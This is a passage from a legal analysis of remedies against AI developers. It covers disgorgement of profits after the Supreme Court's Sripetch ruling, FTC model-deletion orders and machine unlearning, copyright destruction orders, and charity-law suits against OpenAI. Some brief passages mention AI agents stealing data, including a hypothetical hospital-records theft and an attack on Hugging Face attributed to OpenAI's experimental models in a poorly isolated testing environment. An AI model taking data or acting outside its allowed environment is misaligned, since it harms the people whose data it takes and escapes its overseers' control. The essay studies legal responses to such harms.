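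Courts therefore must subtract legitimate expenses. According to the news site Law & Crime, Justice Sotomayor suggested that the couple's lease payments and medical equipment might qualify because they had some value apart from the fraud. When the case went back to the trial judge, he reduced the award to about $20.9 million.

An act of Congress that took effect on 1 January 2021, six months after *Liu*, named disgorgement as one of the SEC's remedies and gave the agency ten years, instead of five, to seek it for deliberate or reckless fraud. The act describes what the defendant must give up as "unjust enrichment" but does not specify whether the money still has to go to victims.

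### Profit without a loss

Ongkaruck Sripetch ran frauds involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. In some of these frauds, he and his partners bought shares, promoted them and sold them after the price rose. The SEC asked for more than $4.1 million. Sripetch replied that the SEC had no evidence that any investor had lost money, so there were no victims to receive the award. According to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about the liability of company directors, the appeals courts disagreed about whether the SEC had to prove a loss, and the split troubled the agency enough that it did not oppose Supreme Court review.

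On 4 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the SEC. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that courts measure disgorgement by the defendant's gain, so a victim needs to show only that the defendant interfered with their legally protected interests. In one of his examples, a Kentucky man opened a cave to tourists, and about a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour had no way into the cave and lost nothing, but in 1936 a court awarded him a third of the profits.

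Sripetch also argued that *Liu* had described disgorgement as restoring the status quo, and that paying people who had lost nothing would leave them better off than before. Gorsuch answered that when a wrongdoer gains and nobody loses, no order can put both sides back where they started. A court must either take the gain away or let the wrongdoer keep it, and courts of equity have traditionally taken it away.

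The ruling helps when harm is spread across many people, as when a developer misleads millions of users about what it does with their conversations and few can prove they lost money. It also lets a court deal with a company that broke the law by cutting corners on a dangerous test, happened to cause no harm, and made money by launching early.

But somebody's legal rights must still have been violated, and that could exclude many of the people whom AI endangers. Customers have a right not to be deceived, but people who have never used the product may have no comparable right if a reckless test exposes them to a small chance of disaster. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the Court to rule that the SEC cannot take profits from a violation that does not infringe any investor's rights. The justices declined to address this because Sripetch had not disputed that he violated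 his victims' rights, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes.

Another law firm's summary, Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026), calls the rule about loss the opinion's only clear holding. The Court also left open whether the 2021 law lets the SEC keep the money, and what should happen when it is impractical to find and pay the victims. If a company made $100 million by misleading 40 million people, each would get $2.50, and finding and paying them might cost more than that. A court that insisted on paying victims could therefore refuse disgorgement where the harm is most widely spread.

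### Whether a jury must decide

In federal court, the right to a jury covers legal remedies but not equitable ones. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) concerned a $300,000 penalty that the SEC had imposed through its in-house tribunal on George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm. The Supreme Court held six to three that they were entitled to a jury, because a payment designed to punish or deter is a legal remedy. In *Sripetch*, Gorsuch cited *Jarkesy* to warn of the questions that would arise if the SEC used disgorgement to collect penalties.

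Justice Thomas argued in a separate opinion that disgorgement already requires a jury. He wrote that it differs from the traditional equitable remedies for returning money. Some of those required the plaintiff to trace particular property into the defendant's hands. Another made trustees, and others in a similar position of trust, account for what they had earned with someone else's property. A person who commits securities fraud is usually not the victim's trustee, and pays the profit to a government agency that never owned it. In 2021, Congress also listed disgorgement separately from "equitable relief" and gave each its own time limit.

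Thomas's argument from the wording of the statute is fairly strong. He also claimed that the SEC runs disgorgement like a system of fines, because in 2024 it won orders for $6.1 billion and returned only $345 million to victims. Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem, since he notes in a footnote that the SEC collected less than $6.1 billion and told the Court it earmarks 88% of what it collects for distribution. Money paid out in one year may also come from orders made much earlier. Annual totals also vary a lot. *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026) puts disgorgement and interest at $10.8 billion in fiscal 2025, a large share of it from one long-running case.

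Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about the nature of disgorgement, so the Supreme Court may well take up the question. A right to a jury would probably make cases slower and more expensive, and jurors would have to choose between rival experts on AI company accounts. It would not always help a developer, since jurors might be less forgiving than a judge.

The federal right to a civil jury does not bind state courts. In *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that the state constitution gives no right to a jury when the government sues under the UCL for an injunction and civil penalties. California had not yet added disgorgement to the attorney general's remedies at the time, so OpenAI could still ask for a jury on a disgorgement claim.

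### Who else can take a developer's profits

The SEC can act only where somebody has broken securities law, usually by misleading investors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would be the more natural agency to act for misled users, but the Supreme Court removed its main way of recovering their money in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021). The case concerned Scott Tucker's companies, which had made short-term loans on misleading terms. A customer who borrowed $300 and expected to repay $390 could end up paying $975. A trial court had ordered Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion.

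The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the order. The FTC had relied on a provision that allows courts to grant a "permanent injunction", and the justices held that this did not include money. The SEC had won in *Liu* because its statute allows "any equitable relief". In 2021 the FTC told Congress that its cases had returned $11.2 billion to consumers over the previous five years.

The FTC can still seek refunds from a company that breaks one of its specific rules. Otherwise it must win a slow administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Lying about safety testing might meet that standard, but careless testing probably would not.

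California's highest court had already limited private suits under the UCL in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003). Korea Supply represented a company bidding to sell radar equipment to South Korea, and expected a commission of more than $30 million. The contract went to Loral, which later became part of Lockheed Martin. Korea Supply sued for the profits, alleging that Loral had won by offering Korean officials bribes and sexual favours, according to Proskauer's *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp., 29 Cal. 4th 1134 (2003)* (2003).

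The court held that the UCL allows restitution but not disgorgement of profits that never belonged to the plaintiff. South Korea had paid Lockheed, and Korea Supply had only hoped for a commission, so Lockheed had nothing to return to it. Korea Supply could still seek the lost commission through a claim for damages. Under this rule, a hospital whose records an AI agent stole could not claim the developer's profits under the UCL, and the nonprofits suing the five developers cannot claim those developers' profits either.

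Soon after the decision, state legislators dropped a proposal to add disgorgement to the UCL, as FindLaw's *California Legislature Eliminates “Disgorgement Provisions” In Proposed Amendments to B&PC 17200* describes. Twenty years later they let courts award it, but only in cases that the attorney general brings under the UCL or the state's false advertising law (Public.Law, *Government Code section 12527.6*). Bonta sponsored the 2023 bill, and nobody registered opposition to it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Unfair competition and false advertising* (2023). The section gives him clear authority to seek OpenAI's profits through his UCL claim, but it does not cover nuisance claims, and other public prosecutors cannot use it.

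The court must take into account any penalties and restitution it orders, so a large penalty could reduce the disgorgement. The money goes into a state fund for people who were awarded restitution in other cases against defendants who could not pay. This avoids having to find millions of OpenAI users and pay them a few dollars each, though it seems odd that OpenAI's profits might go to customers cheated by a car dealer that then went bankrupt.

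The section gives no method for calculating the profit. California judges will probably look to the state's other disgorgement cases, which generally limit the award to net profit from the wrong. Other states have their own rules. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Florida also seeks disgorgement in its suit against OpenAI.

### Working out the profit

A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and $3 billion in costs. It spent $1 billion on computing power to serve its customers, $400 million on developing the models it now sells, $1.1 billion on next year's models and $500 million on offices, administration and other overheads. It told business customers that its staff monitored every test of a dangerous model day and night, but nobody worked nights. A court finds that this statement was unlawful.

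The calculation starts with gross receipts of $2 billion. After *Liu*, a federal court must then subtract legitimate expenses. If it subtracts all $3 billion of the company's expenses, the company has a loss of $1 billion and owes nothing. On this approach, a developer could deceive its customers every year and never disgorge anything, as long as it spent enough on its next model.

But the court counts only the profit from the unlawful promise, not the profit from the whole business. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Holds SEC Need Not Prove Investor Losses to Obtain Disgorgement* explains that gains from legitimate activity or market forces do not count. Most customers presumably bought the product because it was good. Suppose the evidence shows that 10% of revenue, or $200 million, came from customers who would have gone elsewhere if they had known the truth. The plaintiff might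 prove this with contracts that mention monitoring, or with emails from the sales team.

In SEC cases, courts have long required the agency to show only a reasonable approximation of the profit from the violation. The defendant then has to show that the figure is wrong. The leading case is *SEC v. First City Financial* (D.C. Cir. 1989). The defendant bears the risk of uncertainty because its wrongdoing created it.

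The court then has to decide which costs to set against the $200 million:

| Costs that the court subtracts | Amount | Net profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of all costs | $300 million | None (a loss of $100 million) |
| 10% of all costs except next year's models | $190 million | $10 million |
| Only the computing power that served these customers | $100 million | $100 million |

The last method has the best legal support. Under the Restatement (Third) of Restitution, an influential summary of the law that the Supreme Court relied on in *Sripetch*, a defendant can normally subtract the extra costs of making the wrongful sales. It cannot subtract ordinary overheads that it would have paid anyway. The developer would have trained its models and rented its offices even without the extra $200 million, so the unlawful sales left it $100 million better off. Without them, its overall loss would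 have been $1.1 billion.

The developer can reasonably respond that training is the main cost of an AI model, and that leaving it out makes nearly any sale look very profitable. This argument is stronger when the wrong affects the whole model. If a company built a model on data it had no right to use, and would not have built it otherwise, the training bill is a cost of the wrongful product. A court might have to subtract that cost from revenue, unless it decided that the spending had no legitimate value. Another possible remedy is to destroy the model.

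Costs and revenue also fall in different years. In a 2025 interview, Amodei gave the example of a model that costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the next year, while the company spends $1 billion on its successor. Ignoring other costs, the first model makes a profit of $100 million, but the company's accounts for the second year show a loss of $800 million. A court would therefore find profit to disgorge if it calculated profit for each model separately, but not if it used the annual accounts.

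The last step is to decide who receives the money. Under *Liu*, the $100 million would go to the misled customers. With 20,000 customers, the average payment would be $5,000, which is easily worth distributing. In a case brought by California's attorney general, the money would go to the state fund. In either case, people endangered by the unmonitored tests would get nothing unless they were also customers.

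### Money the developer saved

If the unlawful act is the careless testing itself, rather than a promise about it, the link to revenue is much weaker because the careless testing did not lead anyone to buy the product. The attorney general faces this problem with OpenAI's experimental models, which were not on sale. A court could instead base disgorgement on what the developer saved by not testing properly.

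One of the cases Gorsuch cited is an old precedent for this. In *Olwell v. Nye & Nissen* (1946), an egg company in Washington state used another man's egg-washing machine without permission while he had it in storage and had no use for it. The court measured the company's gain as the wages it saved by not washing the eggs by hand. Judges make a similar calculation when they set penalties under the Clean Water Act, which requires them to consider a polluter's economic benefit from the violation, including the cost of equipment it should have installed.

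Suppose night-time monitoring would have cost the hypothetical developer $30 million a year, and the developer skipped it for two years. It saved $60 million, plus interest. That is true even if the company made no profit, because obeying the law would have made its losses $60 million larger.

It may be harder to prove how much the developer should have spent, because no accepted standard exists for securing tests of frontier models. A plaintiff could use the developer's own safety policy, an internal budget request that managers turned down or what the company spent after an accident. Developers will also object that *Liu* limits disgorgement to net profits and that a smaller loss isn't a profit. *Olwell* is a good answer to that objection, though no court appears to have applied it to spending on AI safety.

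A developer that skips a test may gain more from releasing its model sooner than from saving the cost of the test. If a model brings in $400 million a year, and half of that is spent on computing power to run it, releasing it three months early earns an extra $50 million after computing costs. To calculate that gain, the court would need to know how long proper testing would have taken and whether the model would have passed.

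Whether giving up such gains would deter anyone is a separate question.

### Share prices and executives

An unprofitable AI company can still be worth a great deal, and much of what it gains from a false safety claim may come from investors. Suppose the hypothetical developer sells new shares for $5 billion, at a valuation of $50 billion. If its false claims raised the price by 2%, investors overpaid by about $100 million. The company received that money, so a court could treat it as a gain from the deception.

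The false claims would also have added roughly $900 million to the value of everyone else's shares. A court could not take this from the company, because the gain belongs to the shareholders, many of whom did nothing wrong. The 2% would also be hard to estimate, because a private company's value may change only when it raises money, and by then it may have released a new model or signed a large contract.

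Disgorgement is easier to obtain from executives who have sold shares. One who sold $40 million of stock at a price that was 2% too high gained about $800,000 from the deception. If the executive has kept the shares, the gain exists only on paper. The SEC has long held that unrealised gains count in insider trading cases, according to an article on JD Supra, where law firms publish commentary. The agency relies on a 1983 appeals court decision about a company chairman who bought shares before good news and held them for more than a year. The court calculated his profit using the share price a reasonable time after the news, regardless of what he later sold them for.

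The same article suggests that *Liu* gives defendants new arguments against this. A founder who can't yet sell shares in a private company has a better argument than someone whose stock is publicly traded and has a daily price. A court could order the founder to give up part of the proceeds of any future sale, but it would then have to separate the effect of an old lie from years of later growth.

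### The SEC's cases on false claims about AI

The SEC has punished companies for making false claims about AI, although the sums have been small. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay civil penalties of $225,000 and $175,000. Delphia had falsely told clients that it used their data to make its AI better at picking investments. Neither settlement required disgorgement.

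Rimar Capital was closer to an ordinary disgorgement case. Its owner, Itai Liptz, raised about $3.7 million from 45 investors by claiming that the company had an AI-driven trading platform. The SEC said that the platform did not exist and that Liptz had spent some of the company's money on himself. In October 2024 he agreed to pay $213,611 in disgorgement and interest, less than 6% of what investors had put in, and a $250,000 penalty.

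These cases involved firms that exaggerated what their AI could do. The SEC could bring the same kind of case against a frontier developer that exaggerated how safely it tested its models, if a reasonable investor would have considered the truth important. The developer's shares would not have to trade on a stock exchange, because the law against securities fraud also covers private sales. But any money paid to victims would go to the investors, and the people whom the unsafe tests put at risk would have no claim to it.

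## Deleting models built on unlawful conduct

Model deletion forces a developer to destroy its model. Courts can order it even when a developer spends more than it earns and so may have no profit to take. The FTC introduced this remedy in 2019 and has used it mainly against companies that misused personal data. Copyright owners have since asked courts for it in suits against the developers of large language models, where an order could destroy a company's most valuable asset.

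An order to erase only the data would often achieve little. Training uses data to set a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the weights still work after the company erases the data. A company that broke the law to build a product could therefore keep it.

### How the FTC developed the remedy

Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, used an app to collect information about more than 50 million Facebook users. The app told people that it would not take identifying details, but it recorded their Facebook user IDs. The firm used the data to build psychological profiles of voters. In November 2019 the FTC ordered it to destroy the data and whatever it had built even partly from them, including "any algorithms or equations." *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) treats this as the first order of its kind.

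| Company | Year | What the FTC alleged | How the order came about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | It collected Facebook users' data by deception | FTC decision that the firm did not oppose |
| Everalbum | 2021 | It misled users about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Settlement |
| WW and Kurbo | 2022 | They collected children's data without their parents' verified consent | Settlement |
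| Rite Aid | 2023 | It used face recognition on shoppers without reasonable safeguards | Settlement |

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app that grouped pictures by the faces in them. It turned face recognition on by default, for a long time gave most users no way to turn it off, and trained its own system on their photos. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, owned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. Each settlement required the company to delete every model it had developed "in whole or in part" using the data. That wording sets no minimum, so a company would have to delete a model trained on a million photos even if it had misused only one of them.

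Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Its staff called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her with a picture of someone described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They also searched an 11-year-old girl after another false match. The FTC objected to how Rite Aid used the system and did not allege that it had collected the photos unlawfully. The settlement still required the company to delete the photos and any models derived from them, and to tell anyone who had received the photos to do the same. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) regards this as a major expansion of the remedy.

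By January 2025 the FTC had obtained similar orders against at least seven other companies. One was the camera maker Ring, whose order excused any deletion that was technically infeasible.

No company has made a court decide whether the FTC can require the deletion of models built on unlawful conduct. Cambridge Analytica had gone out of business in 2018, and the other companies settled. The WW and Rite Aid settlements went before judges, but neither judge had to decide whether the FTC could have forced deletion on a company that contested it. Wilf-Townsend found no ruling on the remedy as of 2025.

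The FTC's best source of authority for requiring deletion is probably its power to seek permanent injunctions. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that this power does not let the agency recover money, but Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion survives because it is not a payment and restrains future conduct. In a Jotwell review, the law professor Margot Kaminski suggests that commissioners may have been developing deletion as a substitute for the money remedy they had lost. The FTC had announced the Everalbum settlement before the Court ruled, so the ruling cannot explain why the agency began to use deletion, though it may explain why the agency used it more often afterwards.

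### What a company must do to comply

Suppose a court orders a developer to delete the models it trained partly on 200,000 customer emails that it had promised not to use. The developer has to find every dataset that contains the emails, then every model it trained on those datasets, including versions saved partway through training or later adapted for particular customers. If it kept no record of which data went into which model, it may have to delete all of its models or risk contempt.

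The developer may normally build a replacement from data it has a right to use. Retraining from scratch without the emails is the surest way to remove their influence, but the developer must keep the old model out of the process, since a model that writes or selects training data for its successor can pass on what it learned. The developer also has to pay for training again. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates that training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Achille, Kearns and colleagues survey the technical options in *AI Model Disgorgement* (2024). They regard retraining as impractical for very large models and look for ways to avoid it.

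A developer can reduce the retraining needed to remove unlawful data by training separate models on separate parts of its data, as Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). It might split the data into 20 equal parts, train a model on each and combine their answers. If all the unlawful data are in one part, the developer retrains only that part's model, on 5% of the data. But 60 unlawful records scattered at random would land in about 19 of the 20 parts, so the developer would have to retrain almost every model.

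Sorting the data by source before training solves much of that problem. The Allen Institute for AI did this with FlexOlmo, a language model it released in 2025. Data owners can each train a module on their own data, and the developer can later remove one module without retraining the rest. This helps only a developer that planned for it, and only with data it kept out of the shared part of the model.

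Approximate unlearning needs no such planning, because the developer adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. This is much cheaper than retraining, but it is hard to tell whether it has worked. *MUSE* (Shi et al., 2024) tested eight methods for removing Harry Potter books and news articles from models with 7 billion weights. Most methods made the models less able to repeat the text, but with seven of the eight, an outsider could still get strong clues about whether a given text had been in the training data. The methods also often made the models worse at other tasks.

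Material that a model seems to have lost can also come back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues took models that had been through unlearning and rounded their weights to 4 bits each, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after. These methods change the weights so little that rounding undoes most of the change. A court's expert who tested only the unrounded models would have reported that the unlearning had mostly worked.

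Under the FTC's usual wording, even perfect unlearning would not be enough, because the company would still have a model developed partly with unlawful data. Unlearning matters more as something a court could order instead of deletion. It may be good enough to stop a chatbot from revealing somebody's address in ordinary use. It is much less reassuring against a determined attacker, or when the information is how to make a pathogen.

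### Distilled models and released weights

Developers often use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. If a court orders a developer to destroy the larger model, the smaller one may still have much of the larger one's ability, even though it was not trained on the unlawful data itself. Whether the order covers the smaller model depends on the wording. Under the Cambridge Analytica order's wording, the smaller model probably "originated" partly from the data. It is less clear that the company developed it "using" the data, as the Everalbum order requires. A lawyer drafting an order against a frontier developer should mention distilled models expressly.

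Checking the data passed between the two models may not show what the smaller one inherited. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues set up a model to favour owls and used it to generate lists of numbers with no apparent connection to owls. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls if both had started from the same base model.

Distillation can also help with removal. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that suppresses some knowledge in a model and then trains a partly scrambled copy of the model on its outputs. The copy resisted attempts to restore the knowledge about as well as a model retrained from scratch, with 60% to 80% of the computing. The experiments used small models, so a court should want to see the result repeated on a large one before relying on it.

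Once a developer has published a model's weights, deletion may be impossible. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's Llama, which other people have copied millions of times. Court orders generally bind only the parties and those acting with them, so an order against Meta would leave nearly all of those copies in use. The FTC could make a company ask others to delete their copies, as it made Rite Aid do with photos, but Lee says it is unclear what would happen if the recipients refused.

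A judge might reasonably decide that deleting Meta's own copy would achieve too little to be worth ordering. But if courts always reasoned this way, a developer could protect an unlawful model by giving it away. For a dangerous model, only a court order made before the release is likely to work.

### When deletion costs more than the wrong

Wilf-Townsend's main objection to the FTC's formula is that it amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which any amount of unlawful data requires deleting the whole model. This was probably reasonable for Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum, which had built specialised models largely from the data they misused, but it would be very different for a large language model.

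The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. If using Shakespeare had been unlawful, a rule requiring deletion of any model trained on unlawfully used data would have required deleting GPT-4 because of 0.000009% of its training data. The same percentage of the estimated $78 million training cost is about $7. Shakespeare is presumably worth more per word than an average web page, but GPT-4 would write software and translate documents about as well without his works.

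Deletion takes the whole model, whereas ordinary disgorgement would take only the profit that came from the wrong. This gives people with small claims the kind of leverage that worried Justice Kennedy in *eBay*. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion and a blogger has a 1% chance of getting a court to order its deletion over one post. The developer's expected loss is $100 million, so it would pay the blogger $1 million to drop the case, even if a licence for the post would have cost $50.

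Wilf-Townsend would have the judge first estimate how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion would usually be appropriate. If little did, the judge would consider whether the developer knew it was breaking the law, how much harm the model would continue to cause, how deletion would affect other people and whether a milder order would work. Courts already do something similar when a landowner's building crosses a neighbour's boundary. If the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know about the intrusion, they usually let the building stand and award the neighbour money.

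In her Jotwell review, Kaminski objects that this brings back the valuation problems that deletion was supposed to avoid. She has a point, but a rough estimate will often be enough. One novel, for example, clearly contributes little to GPT-4. Intermediate cases are harder. Thomson Reuters adapted GPT-4 into a legal assistant using more than 30,000 legal questions, a tiny amount of data that probably accounts for much of the product's value to lawyers. If using those questions had been unlawful, a court could sensibly order the company to delete the legal version but not GPT-4.

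The proportionality test could also fail large groups of people who each suffer only a small loss. If ten million people each supplied a ten-millionth of a model's data, no single claim would justify deletion, even though the developer had no right to any of the data. Wilf-Townsend recognises this and recommends class actions, in which a judge can weigh everyone's interests together. A public agency could do the same for people who have signed away their right to join a class action.

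A private plaintiff who wins deletion may not want the model destroyed. The developer can offer to pay the plaintiff not to enforce the order, and both sides may be better off. Wilf-Townsend sees this as a useful safeguard against waste. Such a deal works well if the plaintiff is the only person the model harms. But if the model also endangers the public, paying the plaintiff does not remove that danger.

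### Why some lawyers want a severe remedy

Supporters of deletion think its severity is useful. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that it should persuade companies that collecting data illegally to train AI is "Not worth it". Her colleague Rohit Chopra had complained in 2019 that a fine for collecting children's data on YouTube would let Google keep an algorithm the data had improved. A large company can treat a fine as a business expense, and an agency may have no good way to work out how large a fine must be to change the company's behaviour.

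Deletion can also stop ongoing harm. Researchers got ChatGPT to repeat more than 10,000 distinct passages from its training data word for word, so a model can still reveal private information after the company erases the original files. A plaintiff who seeks deletion does not have to put a price on the lost privacy, which judges often refuse to do.

*America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022) argues that the threat of deletion gives companies a reason to keep track of their data. A developer that can prove it used the disputed data in only one model loses only that model. Good records also make it possible to train in separable parts. This seems right for an honest company, but a dishonest one might prefer to keep poor records so that nobody can prove which data it used. Courts could remove that temptation by presuming that a developer used the disputed data in any model for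 which it has no records.

Jeremy Straub warns in Lawfare that developers may move to "algorithm havens" abroad, or leave a copy of the model with a foreign partner that could then compete with them. A small company could do this fairly easily, but a frontier developer would find it harder to escape American courts because it would still want American customers.

### Wrongs in making a model and wrongs in using it

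Lee argues that lawyers use one name for two different remedies. The first deals with a wrong in how a company made a model, such as training it on data it took by deception. Like disgorgement, this remedy is meant to deny the company the benefit of the wrong. The second deals with harm from how people use a model, even if the company made it lawfully, and is closer to recalling a car with faulty airbags.

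Deletion occasionally suits the second kind of wrong. Amazon built a tool for screening job applications that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Its engineers removed that bias but could not be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways. Because the tool had no use beyond screening applications, Amazon had little reason to keep it and abandoned it.

In most harmful uses, by contrast, the fault lies with the people using the model. Rite Aid put its system mainly in areas where most or many residents were not white, failed to train its staff, and let them go further than the system recommended. Even a perfectly accurate system would not have fixed all of these problems. The settlement's deletion clause also targeted models built from Rite Aid's photos, but Rite Aid was not in the business of building models and got its software from other companies. Lee concludes that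 the clause placed almost no burden on Rite Aid and did little to deter it. The settlement's five-year ban on using face recognition was much more relevant.

Deleting a general-purpose model would also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose two companies build products on the same language model. One product ranks job applicants and discriminates against women, while the other summarises emails. Destroying the model would break both products. An order to stop using it to rank applicants would end the discrimination without affecting the email product. Kaminski notes in Jotwell that manufacturers and regulators usually treat recalls as a series of steps, from warnings and repairs to a halt to sales with refunds. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss similar alternatives for AI, including ordinary injunctions, further training and unlearning.

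Lee accepts that deletion may be justified when the possible harm is great enough, which is the situation that people worried about frontier AI have in mind. Deleting the experimental models in OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face would have disrupted few outsiders, because OpenAI was not selling them. But if the main fault was a badly isolated testing environment, OpenAI could delete those models and make the same mistake with the next ones. The case for deletion would be stronger if OpenAI had gone on to train a model on records of the attack that contained stolen data, because the wrong would then be in how the company made the model, much like Everalbum's.

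### The FTC's apparent retreat

The FTC now seems less willing to demand deletion. On 30 March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that such remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures", as Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. The same day, the agency announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its parent, Match Group.

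In 2014 OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this. The FTC alleged that OkCupid set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the photos, and that OkCupid and Match later tried to obstruct its investigation. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids the companies from misrepresenting their privacy practices. For ten years they must also create certain records, such as files of privacy complaints, and keep each record for five years. The order does not require anyone to delete data or models.

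Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the OkCupid photos, and told a member of Congress nine days later that it had also deleted the models it trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The certificate suggests that the FTC had asked for the deletion informally. But Clarifai was not a party to the settlement, so a court could not simply punish it for contempt if it had kept a copy. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, but if it had used them for most of the 12 years since it received the photos, it had already gained most of the benefit.

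One settlement and one remark do not prove that the FTC has changed its policy, since the agency had sometimes settled for less than deletion before. In 2023 it let Amazon keep voice-recognition models trained on children's recordings that the company had kept unlawfully, and only restricted how Amazon used such recordings in future. Still, Rite Aid's settlement shows that the FTC could at least have made OkCupid ask Clarifai to delete its models. State attorneys general could take over some of this work, but they have had little success so far. Texas asked a court in 2022 to make Meta destroy face-recognition models, but its 2024 settlement did not require Meta to do so.

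### Destruction under copyright law

Copyright owners can seek deletion without the FTC, because Section 503 of the Copyright Act allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies and of "articles by means of which such copies" can be reproduced. Congress had in mind articles such as printing plates and master recordings. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI, the *New York Times* relied on the section to ask the court to order the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates the newspaper's articles.

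The newspaper first has to show that a model is a copy or a means of making one. A model seems to be both if it can reproduce whole articles, and neither if it learned only general facts about language. European courts disagreed on a related question in November 2025. The High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

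Even a plaintiff who wins that argument is not entitled to have the model destroyed. Under the Copyright Act, a court "may" order destruction, and judges apply the same four-factor test they use for other permanent injunctions. A developer that can reliably block its model from reproducing the plaintiff's work would have a good argument that a filter and damages are enough.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors does not require it to delete its models. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, but that downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. The settlement agreement, which the parties filed that September, requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them within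 30 days after the final judgment. Anthropic may keep material that it must preserve for legal reasons. A federal judge in California gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

The authors had little basis for demanding deletion of the models after Judge Alsup ruled that the training was lawful. Their bargaining power came from statutory damages, which can reach $150,000 for each work that a defendant deliberately infringes. With roughly 480,000 works in the case, Anthropic could in theory have owed about $72 billion, and it settled for around $3,000 a work. Authors who persuaded another court that training itself was unlawful would have a much stronger claim to deletion, and the judge would have to decide how much of the model's value came from their books.

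## Charitable trust remedies and the OpenAI litigation

Charity law can go further than disgorgement and model deletion, which leave the same people in charge of the developer. A court can remove a charity's leaders or undo what they did with its assets. Among the leading AI developers, this mainly concerns OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit and whose operating company a nonprofit still controls. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued to reverse OpenAI's turn towards profit and lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. By then the attorneys general of Delaware and California had agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in exchange for promises about safety.

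### How assets become bound to a purpose

Property usually becomes charitable in one of two ways. A donor can give it for a stated purpose, as when a landowner leaves a field to a town for use as a park. A nonprofit corporation can also state a charitable purpose in its founding documents and then acquire property. California courts treat everything such a corporation owns as held in trust for that purpose, even when donors attached no conditions. The directors may sell or invest the property, but they have to use the proceeds for the same purpose.

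A charity may also commit a breach by switching to a different good cause. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a Los Angeles nonprofit wanted to lease out its hospital and spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The California Court of Appeal held that the nonprofit had to keep running a hospital because that was the purpose in its founding documents.

OpenAI's purpose is much harder to define precisely. The nonprofit exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Two directors could disagree about whether to release a powerful model and both sincerely believe they were serving that purpose.

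### Who may sue

The people a charity is meant to help usually can't enforce its duties, since there may be millions of them and none has a right to a particular benefit. The state attorney general sues on their behalf instead. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Enforcement by the attorney general suits diffuse harm unusually well, because one official can sue for everyone without finding a person who has lost money.

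Courts let a few people besides the attorney general sue, including directors, who can usually challenge their fellow directors' actions. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), California's Supreme Court allowed a minority of trustees to challenge a medical college's plan to stop teaching osteopathy, partly because an attorney general may not learn of a problem that insiders can see. A director of OpenAI's nonprofit would likewise know far more about an unsafe release than an outsider would, but a court might not apply *Holt* to a Delaware corporation.

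The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of the law that judges often follow, also allows suits by the donor who created a trust and by people with a special interest in it, such as the elderly residents of a charitable home that trustees plan to close. Merely sharing the charity's aims is not enough. If it were, a large charity could face a lawsuit every time it made an unpopular decision.

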